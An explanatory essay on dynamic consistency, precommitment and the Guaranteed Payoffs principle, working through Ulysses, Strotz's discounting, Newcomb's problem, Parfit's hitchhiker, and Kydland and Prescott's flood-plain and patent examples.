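# Keeping Commitments When the Outcome Is Certain: Dynamic Consistency, Precommitment and the Guaranteed Payoffs Principle

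## Plans, later choices and what certainty means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. Its textbook form deals with a single choice at one moment. Dynamic choice theory studies choices spread over time, where the value of what an agent does now depends on what she will do later. A series of choices can serve her badly even though each one looks right when she makes it, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem.

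When an agent no longer wants to carry out her plan, it is usually because she failed to foresee something or her tastes changed. In a smaller group of cases, she knows what each option will bring and wants the same things throughout, yet the plan that was best when she made it is worse for her to carry out than to abandon when the time comes. The standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who must pay for a rescue that has already happened. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent in his position pays. Their disagreement depends on a few concepts that economists and philosophers developed for simpler cases.

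### A tree with two choices

Ulysses has to sail past an island where sirens sing. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he first chooses whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If they do, he has no further choice and sails home to Ithaca with some humiliation. If he sails unrestrained, he chooses again within earshot of the sirens, either to continue home without humiliation or to stay on the island for good. Before he sets out, he most wants to sail home unrestrained, and he would rather sail home tied to the mast than stay on the island. He also knows that once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

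Decision theorists draw this as a tree. Each point of choice is a node, each option is a branch, and the outcomes are at the tips. A *plan* specifies in advance what the agent will do at each point of choice. Ulysses has three plans to consider: go bound, go free and stay, or go free and continue home.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns acts to observations, such as "on hearing the sirens, sail on". Unlike a plan, a policy can be evaluated even if no one formed it in advance. A sailor who drifted into earshot without warning would have no plan for the sirens, but we could still ask which policy best serves people in his situation. The distinction is important, though not in Ulysses's case, when an agent faces a choice she had no chance to prepare for and must decide whether she has any reason to follow the policy she would have picked.

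*Dynamic consistency* means that the plan an agent judges best at the start is still the one she judges best, and carries out, at every later point it reaches. In *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2011) requires that whatever the agent finds optimal at a later node also be optimal from the standpoint of any earlier one, and that the converse hold if she has some chance of reaching the later node. Ulysses is dynamically inconsistent because in the harbour he thinks the best plan is to sail unbound and continue home, but at the island he no longer thinks so.

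*Precommitment* is acting now to remove a later option or attach a penalty to it. Ulysses's ropes remove an option, while a pension scheme with a stiff charge for early withdrawal leaves the option available but penalises it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser in Ulysses's position ignores what he knows about his later self. He treats every path through the decision tree as open to him and picks the one he likes best. He then sails unrestrained and ends up on the island, the outcome he ranked last.

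A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He predicts what he will do once he can hear the sirens, rules out any plan he would not carry out, and chooses among the rest. He predicts that if he sails untied he will stay on the island, so he has himself tied up. He gets home, though less comfortably than if he had sailed past untied.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even if another option looks better when the time comes. A resolute Ulysses would sail unrestrained, hear the song, want to stay, and continue home anyway. He would do better than either of the others by the ranking they all started with. But the Ulysses case is weak support for resolute choice, because the song changes what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this change of attitude as putting him outside the conditions in which resolute and sophisticated choosers choose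 differently.

One of Siniscalchi's examples, in which nobody's tastes change, suits the idea better. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent is cautious and values any bet at the lowest expected payoff compatible with what she knows. She can take a safe option, which pays ½ if the ball drawn is amber or blue and 1 if it is green, or she can gamble. The gamble also pays 1 on green. If the ball is not green, she is told so and then bets on amber or blue for a prize of 1.

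Seen from the start, "gamble, then bet on blue" wins on blue or green, which together make up 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture, so the plan is worth ⅔. "Gamble, then bet on amber" might win on only the 30 amber balls, so it is worth ⅓. The safe option is worth ½. If she gambles and learns that the ball is not green, she now prefers to bet on amber, because for all she knows there are no blue balls. A bet on blue is then worth nothing, while a bet on amber is still worth at least ⅓. A naive agent gambles intending to bet on blue, then bets on amber. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch and takes the safe option, worth ½. A resolute agent gambles and bets on blue as planned, keeping the plan worth ⅔.

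The obvious objection to resolute choice is that it is hard to see how an agent could choose against a preference for the sake of a plan if that preference already takes everything into account. If she cares about honouring her commitments, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and once it is included she is simply doing what she prefers. If she is not really free at the later node, the tree was drawn wrongly. The objection does not refute resolute choice, but a defender must give a reason for the later act that is not already part of how the agent ranks the outcomes. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is the best-known advocate of the view that such reasons exist.

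People in the laboratory rarely behave as the sophisticated model predicts. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito ran an experiment that recorded both decisions and evaluations. They classed most of their subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated. No experiment of this sort can settle whether the resolute subjects were right to act as they did.

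### How a plan can fail when nothing is uncertain

The urn involves ignorance. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, set risk and uncertainty aside altogether and found that plans still come apart. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and knows exactly what every schedule will bring. At date τ the person values a schedule by the formula

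Φ_τ = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it yields at that time, and T is the end of the period. The integral adds up satisfaction over the whole period, weighting each time t by λ(t − τ), which depends on how far t lies from the present. As the present moves forward, every future date gets closer and its weight changes, even though the person has learned nothing new.

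Suppose an agent values any later reward at half what it would be worth immediately, and can have either 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today these are worth 5 and 7.5 to her, so she plans to wait for the 15. But tomorrow the 10 will be immediate and worth its full value, while the 15 will still be a day away and worth 7.5, so she will take the 10 instead.

Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. If she discounted at a constant rate, she would keep to her plan. If each day's delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.8, she would compare 8 with 9.6 today and 10 with 12 tomorrow, and would choose to wait both times. If each day's delay halved the value, she would compare 5 with 3.75 today and 10 with 7.5 tomorrow, and would choose the smaller sum both times. Strotz proved that, in his model, consistency requires discounting of this form, λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, because only then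 does the relative weight of two fixed dates stay the same as they approach. Experiments on humans and other animals suggest that actual discounting often departs from it.

She could precommit by arranging today to pay a fine of 3 if she takes the early reward. Tomorrow the early reward would then be worth 7 to her and waiting would be worth 7.5, so she would wait. Strotz precommitted by having his salary paid over twelve months, when he could have had it over nine and earned the interest. He thought the puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

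If she cannot bind herself, she can anticipate which plans she would abandon and look for what Strotz called "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". This approach was later called sophisticated choice. Suppose someone also offers her 6 today if she gives up both later rewards. A naive agent refuses because she expects to wait for the 15, which she values today at 7.5. A sophisticated agent accepts because she knows she would otherwise take the 10, which she values today at only 5.

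He rejected resoluteness. In his view, it is not rational to keep to a schedule that is no longer the best one merely because it once was. He described a person over time as an infinity of individuals, each with a claim to be heard. On that picture, the agent who takes the 10 disagrees with her earlier self, who wanted her to wait, but she is not making a mistake.

### Two rules for valuing an act

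The three ways of choosing in a tree concern how an agent connects her choices. They leave open how she should value a single act when its outcome also depends on the state of the world. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) give different answers. EDT is the rule that one should choose the act on whose performance one would expect the best outcome. CDT is the rule that one should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. Using the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the two formulas for the expected utility (EU) of an act are

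EDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

A is the act, and the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. U(A & Sᵢ) is the agent's utility from doing A in state Sᵢ, and Σᵢ denotes the sum of the products over all the states. P is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The formulas differ only in which probability they contain. P(Sᵢ | A) is the conditional probability of the state given the act, defined as P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A), and it measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state. P(A > Sᵢ) is the probability that if the agent *were* to do A, then Sᵢ *would* obtain. The evidential formula has the form that Armendt attributes to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory. Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, who later gave his own version.

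Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A *predictor*, a party whose earlier act depended on a forecast of the agent's choice, has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. Suppose the forecasts are right nine times in ten and utility equals dollars. On the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. A follower of CDT reasons that her choice cannot change a forecast already made. If p is her probability that the million is there, taking one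 box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both whatever p is.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

Much of this dispute disappears when the agent can see what is in the boxes. If she is certain that S₁ obtains, and nothing she does now can change it, then P(S₁ | A) and P(A > S₁) both equal 1 for every act A she might perform. Each formula then reduces to U(A & S₁), so followers of EDT and CDT both choose the act with the highest utility in S₁.

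The philosopher William MacAskill turned this into a principle that he thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he called it *Guaranteed Payoffs*. It says that in conditions of certainty, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility." He was arguing against functional decision theory (FDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's rule that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure.

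MacAskill uses "certainty" to mean that an agent has no doubt about either which state of the world she is in or how much utility each act would bring her. A diner who knows that the kitchen has only durian and rice left, but has never tasted durian, is certain of the state but not of the payoffs. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows what every combination of forecast and choice would pay, but not which forecast the predictor made. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore applies to neither of them. It would not apply to Newcomb's problem even with a perfect predictor, because an agent who is sure that the forecast matches her choice still doesn't know, before choosing, what the forecast was.

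One might object that no sensible person is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent gives probability 1 to everything in her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty. The near-certainty version would need some care, because a tiny probability can still outweigh everything else if the stakes are high enough.

Guaranteed Payoffs is compatible with precommitment. Ulysses in the harbour is certain that he will stay on the island if he isn't tied up, so being tied up has the highest payoff and is the right choice under the principle. Resolute choice, however, can violate the principle. An agent violates it if she is certain of everything, her utilities already include whatever she cares about in keeping her word, and she still carries out the plan with the lower payoff. The resolute gambler with the urn does not violate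 it, because she is still uncertain about the ball.

### When preferences stay fixed

Ulysses changes his mind about which outcome is better when he hears the Sirens' song, and the impatient agent does so when a reward is near. An agent can also face a choice in which her preferences stay the same. Suppose someone can give her a benefit worth 10, but will do so only if he predicts that she will afterwards do something that leaves her worse off by 1. Getting the benefit without the loss is worth 10 to her, getting both is worth 9, and getting neither is worth 0. She ranks these outcomes the same way beforehand and afterwards.

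If the forecaster is reliable, however, the agent's best plan is to take the benefit and then bear the cost. But once she has the benefit, she is certain to get 9 if she bears the cost and 10 if she refuses. The plan was valuable because the other party would give her the benefit if it expected her to keep to the plan, and it has now done so. A follower of CDT or EDT who cannot precommit refuses, and so does anyone who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs. A reliable forecaster knows this and never gives such people the benefit. A *policy rule* picks the best policy from an earlier standpoint and then acts on it, which can lead an agent to bear the cost. FDT is one of the main examples.

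Strotz's account of conflict between selves does not help here. When the impatient agent takes her 10, at least the person she is tomorrow gets what she wants. But the agent whom the forecaster passes over ends with 0, and at every moment she would rather have had the 9.

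## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the benefit is a lift out of the desert and the later cost is the payment for it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines himself as the hitchhiker. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver there is a stranger. He offers a great reward for a lift home, but he has no money with him and can only promise to pay on arrival. He is *transparent*, meaning he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also *never self-denying*, meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him.

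Once he is home, paying would only make him poorer. He knows in the desert that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there for the night. Nothing worse happens to him in Parfit's version, though later versions add the threat of death. He would have done better if he were trustworthy, which for Parfit means being disposed to keep promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

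Parfit argues that a self-interested hitchhiker cannot simply decide to pay, even though the decision would get him home and so seems to be in his interest, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. A man who knows that he never acts against his interests, and that paying will be against them, knows that he will not pay. If he finds that he can decide to pay after all, he was wrong to think that he is never self-denying.

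### The fare and the odds

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with numbers. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

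Dollars stand for utility here, so the figures already include any value she places on keeping her word to someone who saved her life and any damage that refusing would do to her reputation. If these were worth more than $1,000 to her, paying would be her best option in the city and there would be no puzzle.

In the city, a follower of CDT reasons that the driver has already brought her there and she can't change that now. Paying is worth −1,000 and refusing is worth 0. A follower of EDT gets the same figures. Since she can see that she is in the city, paying would give her no further evidence that she has escaped. Both refuse, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires this because the agent is certain where she is and what each act will cost.

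EDT and CDT give different answers if the story is changed slightly. Suppose the driver has made up her mind, but the agent is blindfolded and does not know whether she is in the car or still in the desert. She must sign or refuse to sign an order to pay on arrival, and this is the choice the driver tried to predict. A follower of EDT signs, because signing is strong evidence that the driver trusted her. A follower of CDT still refuses, because signing cannot change what the driver has decided. A follower of EDT therefore refuses to pay in the original case only because she can see where she is. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this feature of EDT, pointing out that its followers would pay for a blindfold in a parallel problem.

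A follower of FDT pays even after she sees the city. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced "refuse" when she saw it. The driver's forecast depends on that same procedure, so in that case the driver would probably have left her behind.

We can now compare the two dispositions from the hitchhiker's position in the desert, before the driver has judged her. We assume that the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises and lies.

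| Agent's disposition | Driver believes her | Driver does not believe her | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | −1,000 (probability 0.99) | −1,000,000 (probability 0.01) | −10,990 |
| To refuse | 0 (probability 0.01) | −1,000,000 (probability 0.99) | −990,000 |

The disposition to pay is worth $979,010 more than the disposition to refuse. A sophisticated chooser who foresees that she would refuse should therefore pay up to $979,010 for a contract that forces her to pay the driver, if she can sign it before he reads her face. Followers of CDT and EDT would both buy it. A resolute chooser would get the same benefit without a contract.

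The disposition to pay can be better even if the driver is much less accurate than this. If she judges correctly with probability q, the disposition to pay is worth −1,000q − 1,000,000(1 − q), and the disposition to refuse is worth −1,000,000q. Paying is the better disposition when 1,999,000q is greater than 1,000,000, or when q exceeds about 50.03%. This holds even for a gullible driver who gives a lift to 95% of the people who would pay and 94% of those who wouldn't. The extra percentage point would be worth about $10,000 to someone who would pay, which is more than the $1,000 fare.

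Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* similarly notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. It adds that, unlike the mysterious predictors in some other thought experiments, the driver acts for understandable reasons. She wants her money and would rather not go to court for it. Parfit assumed complete transparency to simplify the argument, but he thought his conclusions might apply to real people because we are all transparent to some degree.

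### Three demands that cannot all be met

We might reasonably want a decision rule to meet three conditions. It should obey Guaranteed Payoffs. It should be dynamically consistent, so that an agent who follows it always carries out the plan that was best at the start. And it should have full scope, meaning here that it also applies when other people respond to what the agent will later choose. The hitchhiker case shows that no rule can meet all three.

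1. If the rule has full scope, it applies to the hitchhiker.
2. In the desert, the plan to pay is worth −10,990 and the plan to refuse is worth −990,000, because the driver responds to what the agent will really do. The plan to pay is therefore best.
3. If the rule is dynamically consistent, she carries out that plan and pays in the city.
4. In the city, she is certain that paying will leave her with −1,000 and refusing with 0. If the rule obeys Guaranteed Payoffs, she refuses.
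5. She cannot both pay and refuse.

The conflict doesn't depend on the exact figures. It arises whenever the best plan ends in a step that the agent knows, by the time she takes it, will only leave her worse off.

A sophisticated chooser might dispute step 2, since she considers only plans that she will follow. If a hitchhiker knows that she would refuse to pay in the city, she cannot count paying among these plans. Refusing is then the best plan available to her, and she carries it out if she gets the chance. This is a weak form of consistency, because an agent can achieve it just by predicting her own choices correctly, however bad they are. The three-way conflict concerns the stronger requirement, under which she must rank all the plans that she could physically carry out.

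Followers of CDT and EDT give up dynamic consistency. Yudkowsky and Soares name Burgess and Joyce as causal decision theorists who openly accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, bases a similar position on Hedden's *time-slice rationality*, the view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. On this view, the woman in the city has no special reason to carry out a plan that suited the woman in the desert.

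This case is difficult for anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs on the grounds that it seems foolish to knowingly do worse than one could. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a similar principle, that nobody should choose an act she knows to be worse for her than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports one for sequences of choices. If a perfect judge of faces leaves a refuser in the desert, the refuser knows that she would have been better off promising sincerely and then paying. She can reply that this sequence was never open to her, given how she would choose in the city. But she would then be treating her own later choice as a fixed obstacle, like a broken bridge, which is an odd way for an agent to treat something she will do freely.

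Defenders of policy rules reject Guaranteed Payoffs. They argue mainly that if it is rational to precommit, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had precommitted. A follower of CDT would pay almost a million dollars for a contract that only makes her do what she could physically do without one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) adds that an agent can never do worse by choosing among policies, since she can always pick the policy of responding to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent cannot always copy her.

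To pay after the rescue, according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the hitchhiker must choose a decision rule instead of a single act, and she must also stop conditioning on what she has observed. Choosing a rule is not enough, because if she reaches the city and asks which policy is best given that she is already there, the answer is still to refuse. She has to evaluate "on reaching the city, pay" as though she did not yet know whether she would reach it.

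This can sound like a refusal to learn from experience. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then discovers she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski agrees, saying that the best policy from the earlier standpoint is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. A policy rule departs from ordinary learning only in special cases such as the hitchhiker's, where how agents would respond to an observation affects whether they get to make that observation. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. In the hitchhiker's problem, agents reach the city only if the driver takes them, and she leaves behind most of those who would refuse to pay.

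The argument from precommitment has a gap, however. Signing a contract in the desert causes the driver to trust the agent, while paying in the city only causes the agent to lose $1,000. The value of the contract shows that it is good to be someone who will predictably pay. It does not follow that paying is rational unless an act is rational because it belongs to a good policy, which anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will deny.

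One could instead limit the rule to problems in which only chance and the agent's own acts determine the outcome. An agent with stable preferences who maximises expected utility can meet the other two demands there, because the best choices at each point together make up the best plan. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Joyce the reply that predictors merely reward irrationality. This has a similar effect, since it keeps problems with predictors within the theory but does not count poor results in them against a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is right for some problems. If a predictor rewarded everyone who chose whichever option came first in the alphabet, that would be no reason to choose alphabetically. But they consider a problem fair if the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, whatever her reasoning, as the hitchhiker's driver does. Limiting the rule also has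 a practical drawback, since people decide whether to lend, hire or help partly by guessing what the other person will do afterwards.

### What it means to call a rule coherent

"Coherent" can mean that a rule is free of contradiction, that it is dynamically consistent, or that it recommends its own adoption. A rule can have one of these properties without the others, so showing that one side's rule is incoherent in one sense may not settle the dispute.

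CDT does not contradict itself in this case. Its follower holds that in the desert it is good to be someone who will pay, and that in the city it is bad to pay. These judgements are compatible because the first is about a disposition and the second is about an act. But she is dynamically inconsistent, which is part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to CDT.

Their other complaint is that CDT does not recommend its own adoption. A CDT agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure will do so before she meets the driver. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she will abandon CDT for future problems but keep it for any already under way, instead of switching to FDT. For example, CDT gives her a reason to become someone who would pay a driver who will look at her face tomorrow, but no reason to become someone who would pay a driver who judges her by a photograph taken yesterday, because she cannot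 change the photograph.

It is too much to demand that a rule recommend its own adoption in every environment. MacAskill imagines a world in which followers of FDT are burned at the stake. FDT would be a terrible rule to adopt there, and one can invent a similar world for any other rule. Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a world unfair, because it punishes agents for how they reason rather than for what they choose. MacAskill replies that they have not defined the class of fair problems. The demand therefore counts against CDT only if someone can say which environments matter and why. The hitchhiker's environment seems a good candidate, since her driver does not care how passengers reason.

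MacAskill's charge that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs is not a charge of incoherence in any of the three senses. A hitchhiker who follows FDT ranks the possible outputs of her decision procedure, and she ranks paying above not paying. A critic could say that she contradicts herself because she prefers, all things considered, to keep her money and yet chooses to pay. But this assumes that rational choice follows her ranking of the options still in front of her, which is Guaranteed Payoffs again.

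MacAskill comes closer to charging FDT with contradiction when he examines how it evaluates options. The agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. MacAskill doubts that this supposition has definite consequences, since a false mathematical statement seems to imply either everything or a wildly different universe. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. This is a serious gap in FDT, but it is less damaging to the general idea of choosing by policy. In the hitchhiker's case, we only need to know how often the driver leaves each kind of person behind, which the table shows.

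### Rational irrationality

Parfit had already asked whether a theory is at fault when people who follow it do badly by its own standards. His target was the Self-interest Theory, which he calls S. According to S, each person's ultimate aim is for her own life to go as well as possible, and it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. S therefore implies, as CDT does, that the hitchhiker should not pay once she is home.

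Parfit calls a theory *indirectly individually self-defeating* when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. Sometimes this happens only because she follows the theory badly, like a thief who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught and is often caught. Parfit is interested in people who make no such mistakes and still do worse because of their disposition. The hitchhiker is one, but this can also happen when nobody is reading the agent's face. Kate, a writer who believes that only happiness matters for how well her life goes, cares so much about her books that she sometimes works until she collapses. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would only work less if she cared less about the books, and then her work would bore her and she would be even less happy than she is now.

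Parfit denies that S fails on its own terms in these cases, because S does not require people to be never self-denying. Under S, this is the most rational disposition to have, but the only aim S gives anyone is that her life should go well, and being rational is not a further aim. If the hitchhiker can make herself trustworthy, then under S she should, and she would be irrational not to. If she could have changed but didn't, and she ends up stranded, S is not at fault. Parfit compares her to a patient who dies after ignoring his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate.

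This reply doesn't cover someone who can't change, a case Parfit leaves for later in his book. That case is also the hardest for the hitchhiker, who may not think about her character until a car pulls up.

A critic could still say that a theory must be wrong if it tells people to make themselves act irrationally. Parfit answers with a story he calls *Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe that holds his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber will probably kill the whole family whether or not he gets the gold. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. When the robber tortures him, the man cries out in agony and begs the robber to continue. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber's best option is to flee.

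Parfit says that, on any plausible theory, it was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to lose it. He calls such a case *rational irrationality*. The hitchhiker who makes herself trustworthy and then pays would be another example.

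David Gauthier, who holds that paying is rational, objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changed the story to meet this objection. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the behaviour has no further use. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he gains nothing by it. Parfit regards such acts as unwelcome side-effects of a useful disposition, and thinks we can accept the disposition without calling the acts rational.

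The hitchhiker may need to change her beliefs as well as her dispositions. If she cannot do what she believes is irrational, she can become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping a promise is rational even when it is worse for her. In that case, S implies that she should acquire a belief that contradicts S. Parfit imagines her hiring a hypnotist to give her this belief. He would also have to make her forget why she hired him, because she would lose the belief if she remembered.

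Some philosophers have concluded that the new belief must be true because even S implies that we should hold it. Parfit replies that if S is true, the belief is false because it contradicts S, and if S is false, that implication is no evidence for anything. In his later paper he asks us to imagine a demon who rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Holding this belief would benefit us, but it would still be false.

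Parfit's argument shows that we cannot infer that a theory of rationality is true from the benefits of believing it. This weakens one of the main arguments for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that everyone would want a beloved daughter to follow the rule that gets her the most, and they think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a different one. The hypnotist and demon cases show that it would not be so strange. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the demon rewards a belief while the driver rewards conduct, so the daughter does well because of what she will choose. This difference is real, but it supports only a claim about which choices get rewarded. Parfit would still ask why an act should count as rational because someone has already rewarded it.

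His comparison with the drugged man is less convincing. The man's drugged state protects him even if, by luck, he burns nothing, so his destructive acts are side-effects. But the driver is trying to find out whether the hitchhiker will pay, so a disposition that never led to payment would not be the one the driver is looking for. Parfit can still correctly say that the driver's belief got the hitchhiker home and that the payment did nothing for her. The case therefore depends on whether to judge her payment only by its effects, or together with a disposition that she cannot have without paying.

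### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill offers a modern version of Parfit's position. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he points out that a theory can evaluate many things besides acts, including characters, motives, rules and ways of making decisions. Standard CDT evaluates acts, while *Global CDT* applies the same test to everything, so the right act and the right disposition are each the one with the best expected causal effects. He says this view can handle Parfit's hitchhiker, since it implies that refusing to pay is the right act in the city even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays.

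He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. On his view, the act is irrational and the disposition that produces it is rational. He also separates the standard for judging a choice from the method an agent should use to make it. A chess player wins by delivering checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better using rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. Similarly, an agent may do best by CDT's standard if she never thinks about CDT.

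Global CDT is attractive because it obeys Guaranteed Payoffs and doesn't require anyone to imagine that mathematics is different. It also explains why people are drawn both to paying and to refusing, since we would want our children to be people who pay, but we can see that the payment itself gains them nothing. How much it helps the hitchhiker depends on when she adopts it.

If she does so years before her journey, she learns that she should become someone who keeps her promises, and that the change is worth a great deal of effort. If she succeeds, her expected loss in the desert is 10,990, the same as for a follower of FDT.

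Suppose instead that she has not changed by the time the driver stops. Global CDT still ranks the disposition to pay above the disposition to refuse, but she needs a way to acquire it. If she could do so by making a resolution, she should. If she will still do whatever she judges to be right once she is in the city, she knows that she will refuse. As Parfit described, she then cannot decide to pay, and she has a 99% chance of dying. A follower of FDT in her position does not need to change anything about herself.

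Finally, suppose that she became trustworthy in time and is now standing at the cash machine. If she asks what the right act is, the answer is to walk away. If she would act on that answer, she was never disposed to pay, and the driver would very probably have noticed. So she must either not ask or ignore the answer. MacAskill accepts something close to this. He says that people who keep promises and stand by their friends without analysing the consequences of each decision do more good than people who try to apply the consequentialist standard every time.

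A critic could object that the theory approves of a disposition and an act that the agent cannot have together. Parfit considers a related objection to S, that no theory can demand the impossible, since "ought" implies "can". He answers that the robbery case already shows that an acceptable theory can leave someone unable to avoid acting irrationally, because the man would be irrational not to take the drug and will be irrational once he has taken it. He adds that each irrational act is avoidable in the sense that matters, since the agent would have acted differently if her desires had been different. This is enough to show that global CDT is not contradictory.

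Under Global CDT, as under standard CDT, the hitchhiker should still refuse to pay once she reaches the city. Global CDT also covers what sort of person she should be, but standard CDT could already have covered that if she had treated changing herself as one of her possible acts. MacAskill can accept this because he thinks refusing is the right act. It is a greater problem for someone who wants one rule to follow both when she promises and when payment is due, because the driver will leave her behind if she is going to follow Global CDT in the city.

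## Government promises: the flood plain and inflation

Parfit's driver has to be good at reading faces, but a government can face the hitchhiker's problem with people who have never met its officials, because anyone who knows what the government wants can work out what it will do later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can do worse by its own standards than one that follows a fixed rule. Their argument holds even if everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, this standard never changes, and officials know what effects their decisions will have.

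### Houses on the flood plain

Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but if people do build there, it is best to protect their houses with dams and levees. If people knew the government would not protect the houses, they would not live there. But they know it will once enough of them have built, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams.

The government in Kydland and Prescott's example makes no announcement. It could promise never to help, but as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out, people who have watched earlier bailouts may not believe this time will be different.

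Suppose an empty plain is worth 0 to society, protected houses −5 and unprotected houses −20. The government ranks these outcomes in the same order before and after anyone builds. Once the houses are there, it can only choose between −5 and −20, so under Guaranteed Payoffs, it should protect them.

The government's refusal to protect houses on the flood plain works like a threat. If people believe it, nobody builds, and the government never has to let a house flood. This differs from the hitchhiker's case, where she has to pay because the driver believed her.

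Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is closer to the hitchhiker's case. Once an inventor has spent the money and produced something new, letting everyone copy it is most efficient. But inventors who expected this would have less reason to invest. The government gets the invention first and accepts the harm of a temporary monopoly afterwards, as the hitchhiker gets her lift first and then pays. Kydland and Prescott say that few people would seriously propose withholding patents from finished inventions. Economists instead ask how long patents should last, comparing policies by their effects on inventors who have not yet started work.

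### What the later decision leaves out

Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's decisions in two successive periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in those periods, and S the value that society places on the whole result. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as g₁. An official who waits until the second period and then does what is best will choose g₂ so that

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0

Each ∂ expression gives the rate at which one quantity changes as another rises slightly. The official counts the direct effect of her decision on society and its effect through what people do next. Someone choosing the best plan at the start would add a further term:

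(∂x₁/∂g₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This is the effect that expecting the later decision had on what people did earlier. By the second period they have already acted, so the official leaves this effect out. The two approaches agree only if expectations do not affect people's earlier behaviour, or if changes in that behaviour make no difference to society.

Kydland and Prescott call the official's approach "consistent" because each decision is the best one when she makes it. This is only the weak consistency of a sophisticated chooser, since she will still depart from the plan that was best at the start. They still find it "hard to fault" her. She considers the whole future, so she is not short-sighted.

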